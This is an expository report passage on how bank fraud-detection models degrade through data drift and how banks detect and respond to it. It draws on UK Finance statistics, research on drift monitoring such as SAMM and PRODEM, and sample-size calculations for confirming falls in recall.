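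Live trials have mostly measured speed. At the Chinese retailer JD.com, *SHERLOCK* (2025) randomly assigned 80% of cases to a language-model system and the rest to the old rule-based one. Average review time fell from 15.2 to 3.1 minutes, and the share of recommendations that experts accepted rose from 31% to 82%. The experts may have accepted more because the recommendations were better or because they were more persuasive. The published results cover review time, throughput and acceptance but not missed fraud, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

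A cautious bank would let an agent gather evidence and recommend a decision, but not close the case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an anti-money-laundering agent that can read records and draft a report, but may not freeze accounts or contact customers. An analyst must approve the outcome. US banks have to set such limits themselves because SR 26-2 excludes agentic AI. However, an analyst's approval offers little protection if the analyst accepts any well-written report.

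Random audits could provide the evidence for giving an agent more authority. Suppose a bank wants fraud in at most 1% of the alerts that an agent would close as harmless. In the simplest case, it would need to check 299 of these alerts, chosen at random, and find no fraud in any of them. Ideally, the reviewers would not have read the agent's reasoning. If the bank then switched to a new language model or rewrote the agent's instructions, it would have to start the count again.

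## How do fraud patterns change?

A bank's evidence about a model goes out of date because customers and criminals change what they do. Statisticians call such changes drift. Let *x* stand for a payment's features and *y* for its label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. Three things can change:

- P(*x*), the mix of payments. In December, for example, customers spend more and buy from shops they have never used before.
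- P(*y*|*x*), the probability of fraud for a payment with given features. A second transfer to the same payee might nearly always be safe, until scammers start taking money in instalments.
- P(*y*), the amount of fraud and its mix of types. After a data breach at a large retailer, criminals might use twice as many stolen cards as before, in much the same ways.

Tax and colleagues call these covariate shift, real concept drift and prior shift. They are connected, because

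P(*y* = 1) = Σₓ P(*y* = 1 | *x*) P(*x*)

Suppose 10% of a bank's payments go abroad and 1% of those are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of domestic payments. The overall fraud rate is 0.19%. If the foreign share doubles in the summer holidays, the overall rate rises to 0.28%, but each kind of payment is as risky as before and the model's scores are still right. If the foreign share stays at 10% and the risk of domestic payments doubles, the overall rate also rises to 0.28%, but the model now underestimates the risk of domestic payments, which make up 90% of the total.

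More fraud of a familiar kind can also make the scores wrong. If the fraud rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and the frauds look the same as before, the odds of fraud double for every payment. A payment the model scores at 10% then has a true risk of about 18%. Recall at a fixed threshold does not change, but a bank that sets its threshold by cost will stop too few payments.

### Lower recall from an unchanged model

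Overall recall depends on the mix of frauds as well as on the model. Suppose a model catches 90% of card frauds and 40% of scams:

| Card frauds / scams | Recall on card fraud | Recall on scams | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% / 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 80% / 20% | 85% | 35% | 75% |

Only the mix changes between the first two rows, but overall recall falls by 15 percentage points. The bank needs better defences against scams, but a search for a fault in the model would find nothing. If the mix then returned to 80/20 while recall on both types fell by five points, overall recall would rise from 65% to 75% even though the model had become worse.

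### Belgian shoppers in spring 2015

Some drift follows the calendar. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much one day's payments differed from another's. They used face-to-face payments made with Belgian credit cards over the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May 2015.

Their idea was that if a program can tell which of two days a payment comes from, the days must differ. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day. They then had it sort 10,000 other payments, half from each day, and measured its success with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

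MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

Here a "positive" is a payment from one of the two days, not a fraud. The coefficient is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A forest that assigned 75% of each day's payments to the correct day would score 0.5.

Lucas and colleagues treated these scores as distances between days and used a clustering algorithm to group similar days together. Four groups emerged, which matched the Belgian calendar almost exactly:

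- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays, such as Labour Day and Ascension Day
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays

The researchers trained the forests without fraud labels, so the distances measure differences in P(*x*) and do not show whether fraud itself looks different on a Sunday. To test whether the groups helped detect fraud, they added the type of day to a fraud model as a feature. They trained the model on one week, left a week's gap for labels and tested it on the week after that, repeating the process for five test weeks. The average area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.199 to 0.204, with gains in three of the five weeks. The researchers warn that this small gain might disappear in a model with better features.

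Two of the test weeks fell in the Easter holidays, but their training weeks contained no holiday weekdays, so the model could not learn what fraud looks like on such days. Its results improved in one of the two test weeks and got worse in the other. To recognise Easter fraud patterns, a model needs training data from an earlier Easter.

### Ordinary changes and criminals' responses

New products change payments too. Open banking lets customers pay a shop directly from their bank account through another firm's service. Banks quoted in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) say that fraud is growing broadly in line with the number of these payments. If so, the number of frauds could double as payments doubled, while the risk of each payment stayed the same. This evidence is anecdotal, and the banks are also concerned about newer ways of paying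 and merchants new to the system.

Economic shocks can change fraud much faster. In 2020, when the pandemic closed many shops, UK cases of fraud with lost and stolen cards fell by 30%, while internet-banking fraud cases more than doubled, according to UK Finance. Internet-banking cases peaked at 72,557 in 2021 and fell to 13,669 in 2023. A model trained on 2021 data would have learned from a very different mix of fraud than banks saw in 2023.

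Some apparent shocks to fraud patterns are partly changes in reporting. The City of London Police, the UK's lead force for fraud, linked a 31% annual rise in investment fraud reports to economic uncertainty and volatile markets. But reports jumped in July and September, when many people check their investments. A bank that dated these frauds by when customers reported them, instead of when they paid, could mistake a seasonal rise in reporting for a rise in fraud.

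Criminals also respond to the bank's own controls. Tax and colleagues say that fraudsters tend to repeat attacks that succeed and give up those that fail, which usually produces gradual drift. Fraudsters also sometimes retry old methods, so a pattern that has disappeared can return. The National Crime Agency's *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) describes criminals as reacting quickly to controls by moving to a more profitable type of fraud or deceiving victims in new ways.

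When banks introduced one-time passcodes for online card payments, for example, criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes. UK Finance still credits the extra checks with reducing the average loss. Between 2016 and 2025, cases of remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online or by phone, rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million. Total losses barely changed, so the average loss fell from £300 to £132. If each case were a single payment and a false alarm cost £10, the cost rule would raise the threshold for stopping a payment from 3.2% to 7.0%. The bank should then let through some payments that it would previously have stopped.

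Criminals' adaptation can be hard to tell from ordinary change. A redesigned payment page usually changes the data on the day of its release, while adaptation tends to build up over time. But firms often try a new page on a few users first, which makes an ordinary change look gradual. A bank can also cause drift by improving another of its models. If a better login check stops most account thieves, fewer of them will reach the payment model, and those who do may behave differently. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how fraudsters adapt.

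### From copied cards to scams

A new control can change the type of fraud, as chip cards did. Criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe, but chips made the copies much less useful. UK Finance attributes the fall in counterfeit-card fraud since 2008 to chips. In 2025, counterfeit cards caused £4.7 million of losses, while remote purchases caused £423.5 million, or 71% of all card fraud losses. Remote purchases already accounted for 70% in 2016, the first year in UK Finance's current tables, so most of the move online must have happened earlier. Chips were probably not the only cause, because customers were also moving their shopping online.

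The growth of authorised fraud is more recent. These figures come from UK Finance and, for 2026, from Business Quarter:

| UK payment fraud | 2020 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £783.8m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| Authorised losses | £420.7m | £576.4m | £316m |
| Authorised share of losses | 35% | 45% | 48% |
| Authorised share of cases | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Scams now cause nearly half the losses but are still a small minority of cases, so they affect a model's value detection rate much more than its recall by number. The table leaves out attempts that the banks stopped, so the authorised share would rise if banks got better at blocking card fraud, even if criminals attempted no more scams.

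The types of scam have also changed. In 2020, more than half of the losses came from scams where the victim meant to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal redirected the money. By 2025 their share had fallen to just under a quarter. The rest came from scams where the victim pays the intended person or firm but is deceived about the purpose, as with fake investments, romances and goods that never arrive. Banks can catch some redirected payments by checking that the account name matches the payee, but this does not help when the victim has the correct name for the scammer's account.

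Based on UK Finance's totals, the average number of payments per scam rose from 1.6 in 2020 to 2.1 in 2025, while the average fraudulent payment fell from about £1,720 to £1,110. Investment scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, and romance scams involve nearly ten payments on average. A model that treats a familiar payee as a sign of safety could therefore get worse at detecting scams even if the number of scams stayed the same.

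An independent evaluation published by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator in July 2026 found that the regulator's policies, including mandatory refunds, had reduced scam losses in their first year. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73 million. This may be consistent with UK Finance's rising total, which also covers payments outside the refund scheme. The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in two such types, international transfers and transfers within the same bank. UK Finance also counts losses when banks confirm the fraud, which may be years after the payment if the victim of an investment scam is slow to realise what has happened.

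*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half. Account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. Over the same months, UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud fell by 17%. Most of the cases UK Finance counts are card frauds, so a fall in those could easily hide a rise in account takeover.

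Fraud has also shifted towards scams in Europe, where manipulation of payers accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints of internet crime. Losses were $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year and up from $4.2 billion in 2020. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, compared with $283 million for card and cheque fraud, and more than half of all losses involved cryptocurrency. These figures come from victims' complaints, not bank records, and probably leave out most card fraud because cardholders usually complain to their bank, so a US bank could not use them as the fraud mix for its own payments.

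### How much of the increase is due to AI?

The National Crime Agency assesses that generative AI currently improves existing kinds of fraud rather than creating entirely new ones. In a case it describes from February 2024, criminals used AI-generated likenesses of a company's employees in a video meeting to persuade a finance worker to transfer £20 million.

Official counts of AI-related fraud are still small. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to the City of London Police. The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. It had not published such a count before, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The FBI believes the true numbers could be higher, according to iTnews'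 *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

Both counts depend largely on what victims notice. Victims fooled by a cloned voice may never mention AI, and those who have read about deepfakes may suspect AI where there was none. Growing public awareness could therefore raise the number of reports even if criminals used AI no more than before.

Some victims told the police they believed criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone-banking security. UK Finance reports that losses from telephone-banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. This suggests that criminals are not using cloned voices in this way on a large scale, though fewer people now bank by phone.

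The evidence does not support stronger claims about AI's effect on total losses. UK Finance linked the 2025 increase in scams to AI, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Authorised fraud losses rose by £92 million that year, while the losses that victims connected with AI rose by about £8 million over a slightly later period. Victims may have missed most of the AI involved, but nobody has measured how much they missed. INTERPOL's claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable, repeated in Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over 442bln in 2025*, is also hard to test because criminals do not disclose the profits of similar frauds with and without AI.

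AI-written scam messages may affect a bank's model less than they affect victims. A more convincing message could persuade more people to pay, but the payments might look the same as in earlier scams. The messages would then mainly change P(*y*), the share of payments that are fraudulent.

AI agents that shop and pay for customers could change all three distributions. An agent might make a genuine payment from unfamiliar software, at night, to a shop the customer has never used, and this would look like fraud to a model trained on human shoppers. It may also be unclear how to label a fraud. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a UK think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices and falls for a fake one. The owner gave the agent permission to pay invoices but never saw this payment, and UK rules do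 not make clear whether the fraud counts as authorised.

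## How does a bank notice that a live model is getting worse?

A bank usually suspects that its fraud model is getting worse well before it can prove it. Proof requires labels, and customers often take weeks or months to report the frauds that the model missed. Other signs appear sooner, but they are less conclusive:

| Sign | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments go unscored, or alerts stop | Minutes | A working model that makes worse decisions |
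| The mix of inputs or scores changes | Hours to days | New frauds that resemble genuine payments |
| Recall estimated without labels falls | Days to a month | New frauds that the model scores near zero |
| Customers report more missed frauds | Weeks to months | Frauds that nobody reports |

### Is the system running?

The simplest failure is that the fraud checks stop altogether, as apparently happened at the online payment firm PayPal in August 2025. PayPal collects money for many purchases by direct debit from the customer's bank account, and it normally filters out fraudulent debits before sending requests to banks.

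The BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* (2025) reports that the German Savings Banks Association confirmed that PayPal had initiated unauthorised direct debits against various banks, which significantly affected payments across Europe, particularly in Germany. PayPal said a temporary interruption had affected some transactions and that it had quickly found the cause. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, confirmed that it knew of the incident, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*.

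The amount of money involved is much less certain. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported, without specifying its sources, that German banks had blocked more than €10 billion of PayPal payments. An anonymous banking source told Reuters only that the figure was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* (2025). Both figures include genuine purchases that the banks stopped, so neither is an estimate of fraud.

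Accounts of the timing differ too. The BBC dates the filter's failure to Monday, and Business Recorder dates it to late the previous week. KPMG (2026) analyses a payment provider's breakdown that matches this one. It says the filters were inactive from Friday evening to Monday morning and suspects a technical fault. According to *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, PayPal blamed an error in a system update that weekend.

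If KPMG's timing is right, unchecked debits went through for more than two days, until the receiving banks stepped in. A payment firm can detect a total failure much sooner by counting its own alerts. At the European bank with 4.2 million card payments a day, an intervention rate of 0.5% would mean about 15 interventions a minute. If these were independent, the chance of a working system making none in a minute would be about one in two million. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, the bank would need ten minutes to get equally strong evidence.

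A partial failure is harder to spot. If the checks failed only for a product that normally produces 5% of the interventions, the total would fall from about 15 to 14 a minute, which is well within ordinary variation. The bank should count interventions separately for each product and channel. It can also send test payments with obviously suspicious details through each channel and confirm that the system flags them. Counting unscored payments, late scores and missing fields can reveal other faults before they affect many customers.

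### Have the inputs or scores changed?

A model can run normally while the payments it scores become less like those in its training data. To detect this, banks compare the recent distribution of a feature, or of the fraud scores, with its distribution in a reference period. The most common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI), according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates

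PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of payments in band *i* during the reference period and *a*ᵢ is the recent share. The index is zero if nothing has changed, and banks typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift.

Suppose the shares of payments with low, medium and high scores move from 90%, 8% and 2% to 85%, 10% and 5%. The index is

(−0.05) ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.10/0.08) + 0.03 ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.035

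The index is far below 0.2, although the riskiest band's share of payments has more than doubled. If investigators check every payment in that band, they have two and a half times as much work. The index would reach 0.2 only if the band grew from 2% to more than 12% of payments, with the others shrinking in proportion. A bank should therefore track the share of payments above its threshold directly, as Sift does before a launch.

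The 0.2 limit also stays the same however many payments the bank compares. With *k* bands and *n* payments in each period, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 2(*k* − 1)/*n*. For ten bands and 100 payments in each period, this is 0.18, so the index for a small group of customers could easily exceed the limit when nothing had changed. For a million payments it is 0.00002, so an index of 0.01 would reflect a real change, which might still be harmless.

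Significance tests do not solve this problem, because with enough data they detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test for a shift was highly significant but none of the shifts was important in practice. A better approach is to calculate the index for each day of the past year and see how high it went when the model was working well. The bank should compare Sundays with Sundays and holidays with holidays, since Lucas and colleagues found that Belgian shoppers behaved differently on those days.

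Even a well-chosen limit may fail to reveal a new kind of fraud, because fraud is a small part of the traffic. Suppose a bank usually handles a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and criminals add 1,000 low-scoring frauds. Fraud rises by 50%, but the share of payments in any band changes by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, so the index hardly moves.

The choice of reference period also matters. With a fixed period, ordinary changes accumulate until the alarm is always on. In Solozobov's test on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years through the lending platform Lending Club, natural change pushed a combined warning score to its maximum in the later periods, though the underlying measurements still distinguished added disturbances from natural change. A reference period that moves forward with time avoids a permanent alarm but can miss a slow decline. If the number of high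 scores grew by 1% a day, it would double in 70 days, yet each day would look much like the few days before it.

### Feedzai's automatic alarms

At the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, built a system called SAMM that raises an alarm when scores change suddenly and tries to explain why. It compares the latest half-day's worth of payments, *T*, with the three days' worth before them, *R*. If *M* is the average of the two score distributions, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

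JSD = ½ Σ *R* log₂(*R*/*M*) + ½ Σ *T* log₂(*T*/*M*)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. SAMM raises an alarm when this distance exceeds the 95th percentile of its own past values.

After an alarm, SAMM trains boosted trees to distinguish the payments in *T* from those in *R*. It first removes features that rise or fall steadily with time, because the trees could use them to separate the two periods without finding anything unusual. The features and payments that the trees rely on most may explain the change. For example, if hundreds of purchases of one new phone top the list, a popular sale might be the cause.

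Each report also includes a chart for checking the explanation. It shows how far the distance falls as SAMM removes the highest-ranked payments from *T*, compared with removing payments at random. If the highest-ranked payments are the cause, removing them should reduce the distance much faster.

Pinto and colleagues tested the system on more than 22 million online payments to a mobility company and an online retailer. They gave 100 reports to data scientists who worked with the data every day. Of these, 52 described real alarms and 48 described calm periods, when the distance was close to zero. The data scientists rated each report from 1 to 5 without knowing which type it was. The p-values below are for whether alarms received higher ratings than calm periods:

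| Question | All reports | Mobility company | Online retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a true alarm? | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Is there a clear pattern in the payments? | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Is this a true alarm, now that you have seen the chart? | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Overall, the data scientists could distinguish alarms from calm periods, but they did not find a significantly clearer pattern in the alarms. Their result was stronger after they saw the chart, but the chart displays the distance itself, so a high starting value may have revealed which reports were alarms.

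The results for the retailer were weaker, possibly because of how the researchers set the alarm. Experts had told them to expect more unusual events there, so they lowered the limit to the 85th percentile. But launching a new model during the test had shifted the distance to a new level, and the lower limit probably caused many false alarms before the launch. A bank should restart this kind of comparison whenever it changes the model.

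The test did not measure whether the models had begun to miss more fraud. A percentile limit also produces alarms however well the model is working, because about 5% of values will exceed the 95th percentile even if nothing unusual happens. SAMM is therefore better at flagging unusual days than at measuring a decline in recall.

### What can people tell from the alerts?

A sudden increase in high scores could come from an attack that the model correctly flags or from genuine purchases, such as those made during a shop's sale, that it wrongly flags. Investigators can often tell which within a day by checking a sample of the extra alerts. If 45 out of 50 are genuine purchases, the model is raising more false alarms, but if 45 are frauds, it is catching an attack and the bank may need more investigators.

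A fall in precision is one of the few changes that a bank can measure quickly. A fall in recall is harder to notice because investigators rarely see the frauds that the model missed. Complaints, calls to the fraud line and the number of decisions that staff overturn can provide clues within days or weeks, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cautions that staffing, policy changes and the season can also affect these numbers.

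Growing disagreement between models is another clue. A bank could keep an older model running in shadow and count the payments on which it and the live model disagree. If that count doubles, investigators can examine a sample of those payments. This works only if whatever has changed affects the two models differently, and models trained on similar data may well miss the same new fraud.

### Can a bank estimate recall from the scores?

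If the scores are calibrated, a bank can estimate recall before any labels arrive. It adds up the fraud probabilities of the flagged payments to get the expected number of caught frauds, then divides by the sum for all payments:

estimated recall = Σ(flagged) *p*ᵢ / Σ(all) *p*ᵢ

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes NannyML's version of confidence-based performance estimation as the main open-source method for monitoring performance without labels.

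Suppose a model flags 100 of 10,000 payments. The flagged payments have an average score of 0.6, and the other 9,900 have an average score of 0.002. The bank should expect 60 frauds among the flagged payments and about 20 among the rest, so the estimated recall is 60/80, or 75%.

The method works well when the mix of payments changes but the scores remain accurate. If customers started making more moderately risky payments, the average score of the unflagged payments might rise to 0.004. The bank would then expect about 40 missed frauds instead of 20, and it would see estimated recall fall to 60% the same day.

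Now suppose criminals discover a technique that the model does not recognise, and 40 new frauds receive scores near zero. The model still catches 60 frauds but now misses about 60, so true recall is 50%. The estimate stays at 75% because the new frauds add almost nothing to the sum of the scores. The estimate therefore overstates the model's performance when the bank most needs a warning.

A bank can check its past recall estimates once the labels arrive, but it must first correct any distortion from undersampling. If the estimates for January to March were within two percentage points of the measured recall, the method is probably sound for ordinary conditions, though it could still fail if a new type of fraud appears in April.

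### A second model that predicts mistakes

Some changes might be easier to detect with a model that has learned where the fraud model tends to go wrong. In 2025, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, described a system of this kind called PRODEM, which they developed at Mastercard. (Two 2026 papers on monitoring credit it to other researchers.)

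PRODEM uses two models. The first is an ordinary fraud detector, in this case boosted trees. The second is a larger neural network that receives the same features and learns both to reproduce the first model's score and to estimate the probability that that model's decision is wrong. Sethi and colleagues call this "reverse distillation", because in ordinary distillation a small model learns from a larger one. The larger model can be slow because it does not decide payments.

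The second model trains on a later month than the first, so it learns from mistakes on payments that were new to the fraud detector. In service, it sorts recent payments into the four groups of a confusion matrix without waiting for labels:

| Fraud model's decision | Second model predicts it is right | Second model predicts it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Caught fraud | False alarm |
| Let through | Genuine payment | Missed fraud |

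The system then compares its estimates with a baseline and raises an alarm in any of three cases:

- The value detection rate falls below 75% of its baseline.
- The number of false alarms per caught fraud rises above 125% of its baseline.
- The total number of false alarms rises above 125% of its baseline.

The first limit is fairly loose. If the value detection rate were 80% at baseline, it would have to fall below 60% to trigger an alarm.

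Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on nine months of data from large card issuers. One dataset had more than three million card payments a month, and the other had about five million active accounts a month. The fraud model trained on months 1 and 2 and the second model on month 3, which left six months for testing. The results compare the first test month with the sixth:

| Change over the test | Card payments, actual | Card payments, estimated | Accounts, actual | Accounts, estimated |
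|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value detection rate | −55.6% | −34.1% | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Number of false alarms | +201% | +170% | +173% | +144% |

These are relative changes. A 55.6% decline would take a value detection rate of 60%, for example, down to about 27%.

PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month on both datasets. The other methods took until the fifth or sixth:

| Method | Card payments | Accounts |
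|---|---|---|
| PRODEM | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Uncertainty in the fraud model's scores (entropy) | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Low confidence in the fraud model's decisions | Month 6 | Month 5 |
| Shift in features (Kullback–Leibler divergence) | Month 6 | Month 5 |
| Shift in features (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | Month 6 | Month 6 |

An extra month or two of warning could save a bank a lot of money. However, PRODEM was better at detecting that something had changed than at measuring how much. It underestimated the decline in value detection on card payments by more than 21 percentage points, and overestimated the decline on accounts by almost 19. For individual payments, it found about 65% of the fraud model's mistakes on each dataset, and about a third of the decisions it flagged as mistakes were correct.

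Another problem is that the published formula for the value detection rate divides by the total value of all true frauds, which a bank cannot know until the labels arrive. If the researchers used it as written, their estimates relied on information that a live system would not have. A bank could instead add up the value of the payments that PRODEM classifies as caught or missed frauds, but errors in that total would make the estimate less reliable.

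The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods used for comparison, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With three million payments in each month, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would be significant at the 1% level that the researchers used. It is therefore surprising that the test, applied to 20 features, gave no warning until month 6. The researchers do not explain how they combined the 20 results into one alarm.

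The experiment also left no gap for late labels between the training and test months, so both models started the test with more recent training data than they would have in service. It included no fraud model that stayed accurate, so nobody can tell how often PRODEM would raise a false alarm. The data are private, so outsiders cannot check the results.

### Changes that leave no trace in the features

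All these label-free methods depend on a change appearing in the features or scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* shows what happens when it does not. The study divided the IEEE-CIS card payments into six 30-day periods and used the first to train a simple fraud model. It then applied three kinds of monitor to the other five, covering shifts in the scores, shifts in the features and the model's uncertainty. The payments went through three types of artificial change:

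| Artificial change | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| The same kind of noise, plus some wrong labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, with no change in features | 0 of 5 |

The result had to be zero because the monitors do not use labels, and changing only the labels cannot affect their output. Solozobov obtained the same result on the Lending Club loans, where changing only the outcomes did not change the output of any of four monitors.

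The perfect scores for the other two changes are less informative than they appear. The noise pushed the measure of feature shift to about 13 times the level that already counted as the worst possible. The study counted a change as detected when the combined monitoring score was at least 0.05 lower than the score for an undisturbed copy of the same period. A bank has no such copy of this month's payments, so it would find the shift harder to recognise.

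A bank should monitor some information that its fraud model does not use, because a scam may barely change the features that the model does use. For example, the bank might notice that 30 customers who had no payee in common before have all sent money to one new account this week.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, late 2026) proposes a different approach, which tracks how strongly a system's decisions vary with their costs. The paper proves that this covariance is an upper limit on "regret", the extra cost of deciding without full information. It demonstrates the monitor only on synthetic data, including a fraud example. At a real bank, the cost of approving a payment depends on whether it was fraudulent, so a full calculation would still have to wait for labels.

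### Comparing payments of the same age

Customers' reports eventually provide the missing evidence, but the bank has to group them by the month of the payment rather than the month of the report. Suppose a bank handles a million payments and 2,000 frauds each month, and its recall drops from 80% to 70% at the start of April. The number of missed frauds then rises from 400 to 600 a month. If reports arrive at Ant's pace, the bank will have these cumulative counts at the end of June:

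| Month of payment | Reported within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 262 | 343 | 376 | 393 |
| March | 262 | 343 | 376 | Not yet known |
| April | 393 | 515 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| May | 393 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The problem is obvious from the 30-day column, where the count jumps by half in April. But a manager who looked only at the latest totals would think February and May were equally good months, because both have 393 reports so far.

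By 7 May, the bank would have 30 days of fraud reports for payments made in the first week of April, so it could check that week without waiting for the rest of the month. It would expect about 61 missed frauds but would find about 92, a difference too large to put down to chance.

Missed frauds can rise because the model has got worse or because criminals are attempting more frauds. Suppose criminals attempt 2,000 frauds and the model catches 80% of them, missing 400. Misses would rise to 600 if recall fell to 70%, or if recall stayed at 80% and attempts rose to 3,000. The number of caught frauds helps to distinguish the two cases, because it would fall from 1,600 to 1,400 in the first and rise to 2,400 in the second. Investigators could provide this number within days, although it would leave out frauds that were blocked automatically and never checked.

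Faster reporting can also raise the 30-day count, for example after the bank starts sending a phone notification for every payment. The 90-day or 120-day count would rise much less. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model.

The study also proposes a single score for how well a bank's current evidence supports its decisions. The score combines how complete and fresh the labels are, how reliable the model is, and how closely recent payments resemble earlier ones. Freshness falls by about 2% a day. In a simulation where fraud did not change, the score fell below the study's minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days without new labels.

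The 32-day figure depends heavily on weights and a decay rate that the study chose, so a bank should not use it as a deadline, but the underlying idea is useful. A report that gives recall as 80% should also give the date of the payments and the share of labels likely to have arrived, so that a manager can tell whether the figure describes last month or last winter.

### How many frauds confirm a decline?

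Like a small improvement in a live trial, a small decline in recall takes many confirmed frauds to detect. Suppose a large earlier test established a recall of *R*₀, and the bank wants to know whether it has fallen to *R*₁. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, it needs about

*n* = [ 1.645 √( *R*₀(1 − *R*₀) ) + 0.84 √( *R*₁(1 − *R*₁) ) ]² / (*R*₀ − *R*₁)²

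confirmed frauds, counting both caught and missed ones. The test is one-sided, because the bank is looking only for a decline. The table compares the European bank, which has about 3,400 frauds a day, with a small bank that has 80 a month:

| Recall falls from 80% to | Frauds needed | Time to collect them, European bank | Time to collect them, small bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 110 | Under an hour | 6 weeks |
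| 75% | 420 | 3 hours | 5 months |
| 77% | 1,140 | 8 hours | 14 months |
| 79% | 10,000 | 3 days | 10 years |

Both banks also have to wait for the labels. This wait accounts for almost all of the delay at the European bank, so faster reporting would help a great deal. The small bank's main problem is that it has too few frauds, and it may never be able to confirm a decline of one or two percentage points. It could pool its results with those of other banks that use the same vendor's model, though their customers might face different kinds of fraud. Both banks would need more frauds than the table shows if many came in series on the same cards.

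Checking each type of fraud separately can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose account takeovers make up 300 of a bank's 2,000 monthly frauds, and recall on them falls from 60% to 50%. Overall recall drops by only 1.5 points, from 80% to 78.5%, and the bank would need about 4,500 frauds, or more than two months' worth, to confirm the drop. For takeovers alone, the same formula gives about 150 cases, or two weeks' worth.

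### How often should the alarm go off?

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a bank checks a model on 20 types of fraud and groups of customers each month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one false alarm a month even when nothing is wrong. If the checks are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one each month.

The bank can reduce the risk of a false alarm in each test to 0.25%, which keeps the total risk at about 5% a month. But it would then need about 230 confirmed frauds in a group, instead of 110, to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%. For rare types of fraud, collecting that many could take months longer.

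A reasonable compromise is to set a sensitive limit that triggers a quick investigation and a stricter one for changing the model. After the first alarm, an analyst could check for missing data, examine 50 recent alerts and compare the results with those of an older model. The bank would withdraw or replace the model only if these checks revealed a serious fault or later labels confirmed the decline.

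How sensitive the alarm should be depends on what a late warning would cost. At a bank with 2,000 frauds a month, a fall in recall from 80% to 70% means 200 more missed frauds a month. If these average €500 each, detecting the decline a month earlier saves €100,000, enough to investigate 20 false alarms at €5,000 each. At the small bank with 80 frauds a month, the same decline costs €4,000 a month, less than one investigation.

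## What is done when a model has got worse?

A bank whose model has started to miss more fraud can repair a broken input, add a rule, move the threshold, retrain the model or redesign it. The first three take minutes to days, retraining usually takes weeks, and a redesign can take months. Banks often need both a fast response and a slow one. For example, a rule might stop most of a new attack by the evening, and a retrained model that detects the attack without the rule might be ready the following month.

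### Repairing a broken input

Suppose an update to the bank's app stops sending the device identifier, so every customer appears to be using an unknown device. Engineers can restore the field or switch to an older model that does not need it. Retraining would be a mistake because the new model would learn that unknown devices are normal.

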